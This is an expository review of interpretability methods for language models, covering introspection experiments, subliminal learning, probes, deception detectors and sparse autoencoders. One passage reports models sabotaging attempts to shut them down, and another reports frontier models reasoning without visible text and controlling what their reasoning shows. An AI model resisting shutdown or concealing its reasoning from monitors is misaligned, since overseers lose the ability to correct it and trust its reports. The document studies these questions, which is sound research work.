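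The method can also suggest what a model uses instead. Transformers trained on transcripts of the board game Othello almost always propose legal moves. Different boards sometimes allow the same moves, and the transformer's D score was 0.46 for pairs of such boards, compared with 0.63 for boards with different legal moves. The transformer therefore seems to categorise boards more by their legal moves than by the exact position of the pieces. Training on Othello lowered its overall D score from 0.84 to 0.62 but raised its accuracy on a new task, judging which colour has more pieces, from 75% to 96%, so a model with a low score can evidently still have learned something useful about the board.

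Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure on orbits to the format of the data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so their model had to learn which bins were next to each other, and it learned this rather badly. Liu and colleagues gave their own transformers continuous coordinates and added noise during training to make the predictions more stable. They then looked for physical quantities in the activations.

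The number of past positions a transformer could use affected what its activations encoded best. With 100 positions, they encoded the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, they encoded the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9). The transformers that could use 100 positions also made better predictions. So a model that fails a test for Newton's forces may be using Kepler's ellipses, a real regularity that the test did not include. This doesn't establish what the original model used, but it illustrates a limitation that Vafa and colleagues acknowledge, which is that the method can test only candidates someone has already specified.

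### Correct definitions, wrong applications

A more direct approach is to ask the model what a concept means. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains that this works with people because they misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will give the wrong definition and write haiku with the wrong number of syllables. An examiner can therefore choose a small set of questions, which the paper calls a keystone, that only a person who understands the concept will answer correctly. But if models can misunderstand concepts in ways that people never do, a model might pass the keystone and still have the concept wrong. The paper calls this a potemkin, after the fake villages.

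"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to classify, produce and edit examples of the concepts they had defined correctly. They misclassified about 27% of examples, which the paper reports as a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing. They failed on 40% of the production tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then recognised that it did not rhyme.

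A model might do this because it has a consistent but mistaken notion of the concept, or because it has no single notion. If its notion is consistent, it should accept its own examples. To test this, Mancoridis and colleagues had models produce examples and non-examples of a concept, then asked them in a separate conversation whether each one fitted. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical commentary, removes the original paper's rescaling and reports that models contradicted themselves in 11% of cases overall. The rate ranged from 32% for GPT-4o to 2% for o3-mini, which reasons before it answers. But o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o, at 33% against 23%, on a broader test in which models wrote, answered and graded their own questions, so its consistency about examples did not extend to every task.

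The argument depends on a claim about people that the study illustrates with examples but does not measure. Plenty of students can recite a definition but misapply it. Some of the tasks were also hard. One asked whether posts on a Reddit forum showed particular psychological biases, with expert judgements as the answer key. A model's disagreement with its own examples is also ambiguous evidence, since many people can recognise a good sonnet but can't write one. However, adding correct classifications to the keystone, as a teacher might, improved its predictions only modestly, which supports Mancoridis and colleagues. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are a poor guide to current systems.

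For labels, the gap between defining and applying a category matters more than the exact rates. A model that gives an excellent definition of "harmful request" may not use the same category when it refuses requests, so its refusals need to be tested too.

### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

In all these experiments, somebody reads the outputs and decides what they show. This method fails for subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the design in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. A "teacher" model is instructed to love cats and then continues lists of three-digit numbers. Software discards any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. The remaining lists are used to fine-tune a "student", which in the main experiments is a copy of the same model without the instruction. When asked for its favourite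 animal, the student chooses cats more often than it did before fine-tuning.

The teacher's preference therefore affected its choice of numbers, though a person reading the lists would see nothing about cats. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), preferences for animals also passed through paraphrases of a neutral text, even though the paraphrases were filtered for content. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals, and no human checked that the paraphrases were faithful.

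Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. Cloud and colleagues had trained their open models with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights W₀ alone and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

The rank r limits how complex the correction BA can be, and α sets its size. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. A Qwen model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training at rank 32, it did so in 50.4% when tested with the system prompt used in training, and in 12.9% with an empty one. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites another group that also found the effect only with low-rank training, but treats this limit as part of how the effect works, not as a reason to dismiss it.

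A fragile channel is less alarming as a way for traits to spread between models, but it still shows that outputs can carry information about a model that human readers miss. Statistical analysis may be able to detect that information. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) followed small Pythia models through pretraining and found that a preference for dogs passed on more strongly as the first number in the teacher's replies became more predictable. An auditor could look for such a pattern, but would still have to connect it with dogs. The dependence on prompts also makes auditing harder, because an auditor who asked the Qwen student about animals under the wrong system prompt would have seen little of its new preference.

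### Contrasts that benchmarks lack

Most of these experiments compare conditions that differ in one respect. One kept the insecure code the same and changed the request, and another sent the bored user on either a road trip or a fishing trip. The best designs also include a case that shows the result could have been different, such as the secure code or the search that recovered Newton's law from the true state. An ordinary benchmark may accurately measure how often a model answers its kind of question correctly, but it usually contains no pair of conditions for which two named categories predict different scores.

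Gupta and colleagues cite a review of nine safety benchmarks, of which four did not define the phenomenon they were meant to measure and eight had no human results for comparison. They also describe a dispute about models that sabotaged attempts to shut them down. One research team took this as a sign of self-preservation, but other researchers found that much of the sabotage came from ambiguous instructions and the incentive to finish the task. Both explanations fit the same rate of resistance under the original instructions. They differ when the instructions clearly put shutdown first, because a self-preserving model should still resist and a confused one should comply. Automated auditing tools can try many more such variations of the instructions than a person can, but someone still has to decide which explanations each variation would distinguish.

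## What models say about their own workings

An observer can also ask a model why it refused a request or how it reached an answer. The same training that shaped the model's other outputs shaped its reply. Pretraining text contains many examples of people explaining their decisions, and raters, who see only the text, reward explanations that sound right. A model could therefore learn to give convincing explanations that don't depend on what happened inside it. A self-report gives extra information about an internal state only if a different state would have led to a different report.

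### How Claude added 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic compared a model's explanation of a sum with the computation behind it. Claude 3.5 Haiku computed 36 + 59 along two parallel paths. One path estimated the sum, with a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other found its last digit, with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 leading to a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together they gave 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The estimate could therefore be slightly off, but 89 would have been too low, because it is closer to 85 than to 95.

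The researchers found these paths with an attribution graph, a map of which features contributed to which others as the model produced an answer. To work out what each feature responded to, they gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted the feature's activity on a grid. A feature for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band, and a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 appears as evenly spaced dots.

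The researchers also tested features by changing them. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was active just before the model gave the year in an academic citation, apparently because the model was adding the journal's volume number to the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence for the label, because the feature affected the output as the label implies, even outside ordinary sums.

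When asked how it had got 95, the model replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph for the answer in that conversation contained the same features as before, so the model had not switched to the method it described.

The mismatch need not be a lie, since nothing in this case suggests that the model had a usable record of its method. It learned to explain sums by predicting text in which people explain them, usually by describing how to carry the one, but it learned to add because training strengthened whatever computation produced the right digits. These two kinds of learning need not share any information. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, compare the case to choice blindness, in which people readily explain a choice they did not make.

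A model's reports about what it knows can go wrong in a similar way. The same model said it could not name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the Anthropic researchers, but credited the better-known Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper he did not write. Features for familiar names suppress the features that lead the model to say it can't answer. An answer of "I don't know" may therefore reflect an unfamiliar name more than a failed search for the fact.

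### Reports that an outsider could not make

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, use the term "privileged access" for a report that depends on information in the model's internal states that the input alone doesn't provide. They found that it is easy to design a test that doesn't require such access. They re-examined a study in which Ji-An and colleagues sorted short descriptions of people's conduct into two groups according to Llama-3.1-8B's activations. After seeing some sorted examples, the model could predict the group of a new description, which looked like knowledge of its own activations.

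But in one version of the task, simple classifiers did as well or better using only the words' embeddings, before any layer had processed them. In another version, Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels that defined the groups, so that the groups no longer followed the meaning of the text. The model's accuracy then fell almost to the level of always guessing the larger group.

Other experiments make it harder for the model to guess the answer from its input. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to make choices by giving randomly generated weights to the features of each option. The model could then report those weights accurately without seeing its own choices. Because the weights were random, the model could not have inferred them from general knowledge of what people prefer, so its reports must have drawn on something that the fine-tuning changed. However, the model may have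 acquired a stored description of itself along with the new behaviour, and reported that description rather than the process that makes its choices.

Binder and colleagues found that a model predicts its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour does. Song and colleagues suggest that this is only because models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and a model is most similar to itself.

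### Injecting a concept

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided much of this ambiguity by creating the internal state that the model had to report. For each of 50 words, Lindsey recorded Claude's activation just before it replied to a request such as "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average activation for other words. This left a vector v for the concept. While the model was processing an unrelated prompt, Lindsey added the vector to its activations h at one layer:

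h′ = h + αv

Here α sets the strength of the injection. The model was told in the prompt that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it, and was asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about.

Lindsey wanted a model's report to be accurate and to depend on the state it described. That dependence had to run through the model's internals, not through the model reading its own earlier words. The model also had to register that it had the thought, not just have an urge to say "bread". This last requirement is hard to test directly, but the yes-or-no question provides indirect evidence, because an urge to say "bread" does not by itself produce a "yes". In practice, a second Claude model counted a reply as correct if it was coherent, reported an injected thought, named the right concept and reported the thought before naming it.

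Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the most effective layer and strength. The ordinary production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. A "yes" was therefore strong evidence of an injection, while a "no" was only weak evidence against one. If half of all trials contain an injection and the model misses 80% of them, the probability of an injection after a "no" is 0.4/0.9, or about 44%, which is only slightly below the original 50%. In one failed trial where the injected concept was "ocean", the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm.

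The same vectors did not make Opus 4.1 say "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose answer was "no". But the model depended heavily on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested it had noticed the concept. Even in successful trials, the experiment could verify only that the model had detected a concept and named it correctly. The model's other descriptions, such as a thought feeling "overly intense", may be made up.

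An injected concept might also make the model behave as if it had read the word. To test this, Lindsey injected a concept while the model processed an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to say what word it was thinking about or to copy the sentence exactly. For the word task, a judge matched the reply to one of ten words, so chance was 10%. All the models performed well above chance on both tasks, with Opus 4 and 4.1 the best, so the injection had not simply replaced the text they read.

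In another test, Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's side of the conversation and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. If Lindsey had injected the vector for "bread" before that point, the model more often said the word was intentional and sometimes made up a reason. Injecting a random concept had less effect, and injecting "bread" only after the word had appeared did not produce the same change. The model's answer therefore depended partly on its earlier activations, even when the reason it gave was false.

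### Detecting a thought without knowing what it is

Larger experiments on open models again found that models can detect an injected concept, but cast doubt on whether they can name it. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 3.6% to 53.9% of usable replies and Llama in 4.3% to 31.7%. Neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time, whatever the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then largely guess what it is.

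Qwen gave no false alarms in 30 trials and Llama gave none in 50, but 30 trials can't rule out a rate of several per cent. Injection also made Qwen more likely to agree with strange claims. At one setting, it said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At that layer, it reported injected thoughts more often than it made either claim, so a bias towards "yes" explains only part of the result. This bias may explain the whole result in small models. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that injection raised the score for "yes" just as much when the question was whether the Moon is made of green cheese.

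Asking a model where an injection is, rather than whether there is one, removes the advantage of saying "yes". *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) includes a test in which the model must pick the affected sentence from a list. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) reports that a harder version with ten sentences still gives positive results after allowing for the bias towards "yes".

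*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that Google's Gemma3-27B detects an injected concept and names it through largely separate mechanisms. Detection depends on features that promote the answer "No" by default and on others that suppress those features when something disturbs the activations. Naming relies mostly on mechanisms in later layers. The pretrained version of Gemma claimed an injection about 42% of the time whether or not there was one, so later training had taught the model to distinguish injection from no injection.

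That training also taught it to deny detecting anything. When the researchers removed an internal direction linked to refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from zero to 7.3%. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that a Qwen model with 32 billion weights also usually denied an injection, even though its middle layers carried a clear signal of one. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, with hardly any more false alarms. Its reports also carried 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts was present, up from 0.61, compared with about 3.17 bits (log₂ 9) for perfect identification. This suggests that some information about the injected concept reaches the model's reports, although Lederman and Mahowald object that injection makes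 a concept's name more likely whether or not the model recognises it.

Singh and colleagues doubt that detection involves any self-monitoring by the model. In Lindsey's experiment, "someone changed my activations" and "something is odd here" were true on the same trials. Singh's team separated the two by adding trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these as injections. Even when the prompt offered "the text was manipulated" as a possible answer, the models could not reliably tell manipulated prompts from injections. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* replies that noticing an internal change counts as introspection if the report depends on the change, arises internally and is not just a direct translation of the change into an answer.

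For anyone checking a label, this disagreement matters less than models' weakness at naming their internal states. An auditor asking about a refusal needs to know which category was active, not just that "something is unusual". A category that the model uses every day may not even register as unusual. A model can also fail to report a state that affects its behaviour. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), injected pain states changed what a model did, and the model could learn to name them without error. Before that training, however, its reports of pain exceeded those in matched controls in only one case, by 2.2 percentage points.

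### The part of the model that can reach words

In July 2026, Anthropic published a more general account of which internal contents a model can report. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for directions in Claude's activations that make it more likely to produce a given word now or later. For each layer ℓ, they computed

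J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The derivative measures how a tiny change in the activation at position t changes the last layer's activation at the same or a later position t′. J_ℓ is the average of this derivative over positions and a thousand prompts, taken to pick out directions that generally lead towards a word, not just in one context. The Jacobian lens applies J_ℓ to an activation and scores the result against each token's output vector to produce a ranked list of words. The "J-space" consists of the activations that can be built from a small number of these word directions, usually at most 25. It accounts for no more than a tenth of the variation in activations at any layer.

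When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and then name it, "soccer" ranked high on the list before the model produced the word. Swapping the soccer direction for the rugby direction made it answer "rugby". Gurnee and colleagues then split ordinary concept vectors, made the same way as Lindsey's, into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part held only 6–7% of the vector's variation. But with both parts scaled to the same size, swapping the J-space part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

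Some of this difference follows from the method, which selects directions for their effect on words, so experiments on tasks other than reporting are more informative. In one, the researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped the J-space direction for Spanish with the one for French. The model then said that the passage was in French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, but it continued the passage in Spanish. The J-space category for the language therefore met the use condition for answering questions but not for writing, and a person who relied on the model's answers would have been wrong about what it used to write.

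The question also affects what enters the J-space. Sonnet 4.5 could complete a sentence with an adjective without "adjective" appearing in the lens, but the word appeared when the prompt asked which part of speech would come next. The model evidently used grammatical information in both cases, but that information became available to report only when the task called for it. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that the addition case may reflect the same difference between using information and having it available to report, but say the evidence is not yet sufficient.

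Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, reviewed the paper at Anthropic's request and reproduced its core claims on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda accepts that models have a kind of working memory but regards the J-space as only an approximation of it. The basic lens can identify only concepts that are single tokens. If a model splits numbers into digits, for example, the lens has no entry for "twenty-two". Nanda expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce many false positives, so he recommends it mainly for suggesting hypotheses to test. A word at the top of the lens's list is therefore a candidate label until it passes tests of coverage, use and persistence.

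The neuroscientist Erik Hoel is more critical. In *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, he points out that an older and simpler method, the logit lens, already finds much of the same structure, as the paper acknowledges. He also reports that open models show no clear division into input, workspace and output layers when analysed with Anthropic's code. Dehaene and Naccache, whose theory of consciousness inspired the paper, call the finding a landmark but list differences between the model and the brain, including the model's lack of sustained feedback loops. These differences matter more for whether the model has anything like consciousness than for whether its reports draw on a small part of its activations, a claim that rests on the swapping experiments.

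### Reasoning that stays unwritten

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Unlike Claude's account of carrying the one, this text serves as input for the answer. If a problem is too hard for the model to solve without writing, the text has to contain some of the necessary steps, so a reader can learn from it. This reason for trusting the text becomes weaker as models can do more without writing.

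Gurnee and colleagues directly observed computation that a model did not write out. They told Sonnet 4.5 to evaluate 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. The model wrote only the sentence, but the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. Across tasks like this one, the content a model had to keep track of tended to appear in the lens more often for larger models.

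*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a May 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute, drew on 25 expert interviews to examine how oversight of AI might deteriorate. In December, the institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. So when a model's written reasoning doesn't mention raters or tests, this is weaker evidence about its categories than it was for earlier models. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in November 2026 that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining, so it will probably keep growing as pretraining improves.

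## Reading categories from activations with probes and learned features

Researchers with access to a model's activations can look for its categories there, without relying on what the model writes, but they still have to connect the activations with words. They can choose a label and search the activations for a pattern that fits it, or break the activations into parts and then label each part.

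### Fitting a probe to a label

Suppose some researchers want to know whether a model distinguishes harmful from harmless requests. They write a few thousand requests, label each one themselves, run them through the model and record the activation h at one layer. They then train a linear probe, which computes

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here p is the probability that the probe assigns to "harmful", w is a list of weights as long as h, and b is a single number. Training adjusts w and b, but not the model, until p is close to 1 for the requests labelled harmful and close to 0 for the others. If h = (2, −1), w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, then w · h + b = 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and p is about 0.82. With three or more labels, the probe computes one such sum for each label and converts the sums into probabilities with softmax.

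A linear probe divides the space of activations with a flat boundary. Researchers often prefer it to a more powerful classifier because it can compute so little by itself. If it succeeds on new requests, the activations must already separate the two groups fairly cleanly. A non-linear probe, usually a small neural network, can fit boundaries of other shapes, but it may then compute part of the distinction that researchers attribute to the model.

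### Black and white, or mine and yours

The best-known example of a probe with the wrong labels comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was only the list of squares played so far, with no board, colours or rules. After training, the move it rated most likely was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorisation could not explain this, since a model still had an error rate of only 0.02% when its training data left out one of the four possible opening moves and every game that began with it.

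To test whether the model tracked the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, misclassifying at least 20.4% of squares at every layer, compared with 27–29% for an untrained network. Non-linear probes reduced the error to 1.7%. The model seemed to represent the board, but in a form that no linear probe could read.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network with different labels. Instead of labelling discs by colour, they labelled them by whether they belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Their linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy with the labels mine, yours and empty, compared with at most 75.0% with black, white and empty. On average about half the squares are empty, so a probe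 that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc at random would also get about 75%. The black-and-white probe had probably learned little more than which squares were occupied.

A short calculation explains why the first labels failed. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black exactly when m × t = 1. Suppose that a linear rule, am + bt + c, is positive for every black disc and negative for every white one. Then

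black discs: a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0, which add up to 2c > 0

white discs: a − b + c < 0 and −a + b + c < 0, which add up to 2c < 0

No number c can satisfy both. If the model stores m and t but not their product, a linear probe cannot recover the colours, however long it is trained. A non-linear probe can multiply the two, so it could succeed even if the model had no category for black discs. Its success still showed that the model had done most of the computation needed to find the colours, because the same kind of probe got about a quarter of the squares wrong on an untrained network.

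The model's legal moves could not have revealed whether it stores discs by colour or as "mine" and "yours". If it stored each disc's colour and whose turn it was, it would propose the same moves in every possible game. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found almost the same probe accuracies as Nanda and colleagues, and points out that the rules for a legal move require only knowing whose disc is whose. Colour labels are natural for a spectator, because a disc doesn't change colour just because the turn passes. Researchers may assume that the model uses these labels too, which Nanda and colleagues describe as the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks a category, since the researchers may have been testing for a related one that the model doesn't need.

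The labels "mine" and "yours" do well on two of the three conditions for a match, coverage and use. Coverage was nearly perfect on 1,000 held-out games. When Nanda and colleagues changed a square from "yours" to "mine" inside the model, its moves changed to fit the altered board, so the model used the category. The labels do less well on the third condition, persistence. From about the middle of the game, the model often got all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the whole board, and the probes became less accurate towards the end. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model has simpler ways of finding legal moves once few squares are empty.

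### What a successful probe may have found

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose signals predicted the emotional content of the photographs, because it tested many places without correcting for chance matches. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for interpreting neural networks should be tested in a similar way, by running the same analysis on a network that cannot have learned anything.

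The paper's first test used BERT and a linear probe that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The probe did much better than guessing at every layer. The researchers then gave BERT random weights, 100 times over, and trained a new probe on each random copy. If k of B random copies do at least as well as the real model, the p-value (the probability of such a result if training had made no difference) is

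p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 100 random copies, the p-value cannot be lower than 1/101, or about 0.01. If nine copies matched the trained model, it would be 10/101, or about 0.1, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. This test did not distinguish any layer of the trained BERT from the random copies.

A network with random weights scrambles its input without erasing it, so the word "awful" still produces a recognisable pattern of activations, and a probe can learn that this pattern goes with bad reviews. A probe for harmful requests would probably also do well on a random network, since words like "bomb" and "kill" are already in the input.

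The random copies don't always do as well. BERT's middle layers beat them on parts of speech. A third test in the paper used a small language model, Pythia-160m, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, and passing them through random layers lowered it to about 0.38. The trained layers did slightly better than the embeddings, and by the last layers they were clearly ahead of the random ones. So training added some geographic information, but someone who saw only the final accuracy would have credited the layers with much that was already in the embeddings.

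Comparison with a random network can reveal information that was already in the input, but a probe with enough capacity can also memorise which words go with which labels. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed measuring this with a "control task", in which the probe is trained on labels assigned to words at random. Nothing in the model can correspond to these labels, so the probe can only learn them by memorising. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe identifies parts of speech with 97% accuracy and random labels with 92%, its selectivity is only five points, and the 97% is poor evidence about the model.

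Neither check helps when the labels fit more than one category. If the researchers' harmful requests all contain alarming words and their harmless ones do not, a probe for vocabulary and a probe for harm get the same score. The vocabulary probe might still pass both checks, because the trained model could well represent alarming vocabulary better than a random network does. Researchers can distinguish the two with the same cases that worked in the behavioural experiments, by testing the probe on the question about gutting a fish and the courteous letter that asks for passwords.

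For some labels, nobody knows how to collect such examples. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argued in 2025 that researchers cannot yet properly evaluate deception detectors because they lack cases they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Suppose an assistant tells a user that a file contains no errors when it does. The assistant may be deceiving the user, may have missed the errors, or may be playing a part that its instructions suggested. The right label depends on what the model registered and what it was trying to do, which is what the detector was meant to determine. Researchers can order a model to lie and train a probe on the results, but the probe may then detect obedience to that kind of order rather than deception.

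A probe can also find a category that the model computes but does not use. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites earlier work by Ravichander and colleagues showing that probes detect what a network encodes, which may differ from what it uses. High accuracy on well-chosen new examples therefore supports coverage and some persistence, but doesn't show whether the model uses the category.

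### Rare traits and false alarms

Even a probe with good coverage can be wrong most of the times that it raises an alarm. Suppose a deception probe flags 95% of deceptive conversations and 2% of honest ones, and one conversation in 1,000 is deceptive. In 100,000 conversations the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Honest | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |

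Only 95 of the 2,093 flagged conversations, about 4.5%, are deceptive. If researchers had tested the same probe on equal numbers of deceptive and honest conversations, about 98% of the conversations it flagged (95 of every 97) would have been deceptive.

For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1%. To be reasonably sure that the rate was below 0.1%, a developer would need about 3,000 honest conversations without a false alarm, because at a true rate of 0.1% there is still a 5% chance of seeing none in that many. The test conversations would also have to resemble those the model has in ordinary use.

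A probe like this could still be useful, because someone who read all 2,093 flagged conversations would find 95 of the 100 deceptive ones while reading only about a fiftieth of the total. But about 95% of the alarms would be false, so it would be a mistake to treat a single alarm as showing that the model was deceptive, and a worse mistake to punish the model for alarms during training.

### Breaking activations into features

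A probe can only test labels that somebody has already thought of, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not need labels in advance. SAEs are based on the superposition hypothesis, the idea that a model represents many more features than there are numbers in an activation. Under this hypothesis, each feature is a direction in the space of activations, and the model can fit in so many because only a few are active at once.

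Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the standard design. A first step, the encoder, turns the activation h into a much longer list z:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so most entries of z can be exactly zero. Each entry z_j records how active feature j is. A second step, the decoder, tries to rebuild the activation by adding up the directions d_j of the active features:

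ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b_dec

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the following quantity small, on average over many activations:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation. The second is a penalty that favours having few features active, and only weakly, and λ sets its strength. Some newer designs limit the number of active features directly. For one layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries of 73,728 features, 32 times the number of values in the activation, with 80 to 320 features active at a time.

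These features have no names, and there are too many for people to name by hand. Usually a program collects the passages in which a feature is most active and gives them to a language model, which writes a short explanation that serves as the label. To score the explanation, researchers give it to a language model along with new passages. In one test, called "detection", the model must pick out the passages that contain words on which the feature is active. In another, called "fuzzing", each passage has some words marked, and the model must pick out the passages where the feature is active on the marked words.

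The method favours labels that fit a feature's strongest activations. If a feature's top passages are all requests for explosives, then "requests for weapons", "harmful requests" and "alarming words" all fit. Weaker activations and harmful requests that don't activate the feature would help to choose between these labels, but the explaining model may be given neither.

### Gaps and splits

A feature can be inactive on cases that its label covers. Chanin and colleagues described this problem in 2024 and called it feature absorption. They found a feature that appeared to stand for words beginning with S but was inactive on some of them, such as "short". A more specific feature for "short" had absorbed the information that the word begins with S.

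The penalty term encourages this. Let s and t be perpendicular unit vectors for "begins with S" and the meaning of "short", and suppose the activation on "short" is s + t. A dictionary with the directions s and t needs both features at strength 1, so the penalty is 2λ. If training tilts the second feature's direction to (s + t)/√2, that feature alone reconstructs the activation at strength √2, and the penalty falls to about 1.41λ. The error is zero in both cases, so training favours the second arrangement, in which the feature for S is inactive on "short".

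In the refusing model, a feature for harmful requests could be inactive on the bank letter because another feature, for letters that ask for passwords, had absorbed the harm direction. The passages that activated the harmful-request feature most strongly would all be harmful requests, so its label would look right, but a filter that blocked requests only when the feature was active would let the letter through. The model's own category might have no gap, since absorption happens in the dictionary.

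The size of the dictionary affects which categories appear. In 2025, Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes for the same model and found that some features in the larger ones captured information missing from the smaller ones. But the larger dictionaries did not consist of basic units. When they trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a large dictionary, a feature for Einstein broke down into features such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Similarly, a small dictionary might have one feature for harmful requests where a large one has separate features for weapons, fraud and poison. A researcher asking whether the model has a general category for harm could therefore get either answer, depending on the dictionary size they chose.

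Nobody has a list of a real model's features to check a dictionary against. Korznikov and colleagues therefore made artificial activations by combining 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Some directions were far more common than others, as in real text. Four SAE designs each accounted for about 71% of the variation in these activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the directions the SAEs found were common ones.

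This is a problem for safety, where the categories of interest are often rare. The percentages probably don't carry over to language models, whose directions may be more orderly than random ones. Results also varied with the dictionary's design. When every direction was equally common, the best design recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 directions, while another recovered only three. Both would have passed as reasonable dictionaries by the usual measure, which is how well they rebuilt the activations.

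### Good labels for random networks

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied the salmon test to SAEs. The researchers trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each SAE and had a version of Llama 3.1 70B explain and score them. In many settings, features from the random versions scored about as well as those from the trained model, and the difference was smaller for larger models.

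The scores did reflect real patterns in the activations. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random embedding every time it appeared, so that "dog" had no consistent representation, and the scores fell to about chance. A random network with consistent embeddings still has patterns that go with particular words. An SAE can therefore find a feature for "dog", and an explanation of that feature will be accurate, but this doesn't show that the model has learned a category.

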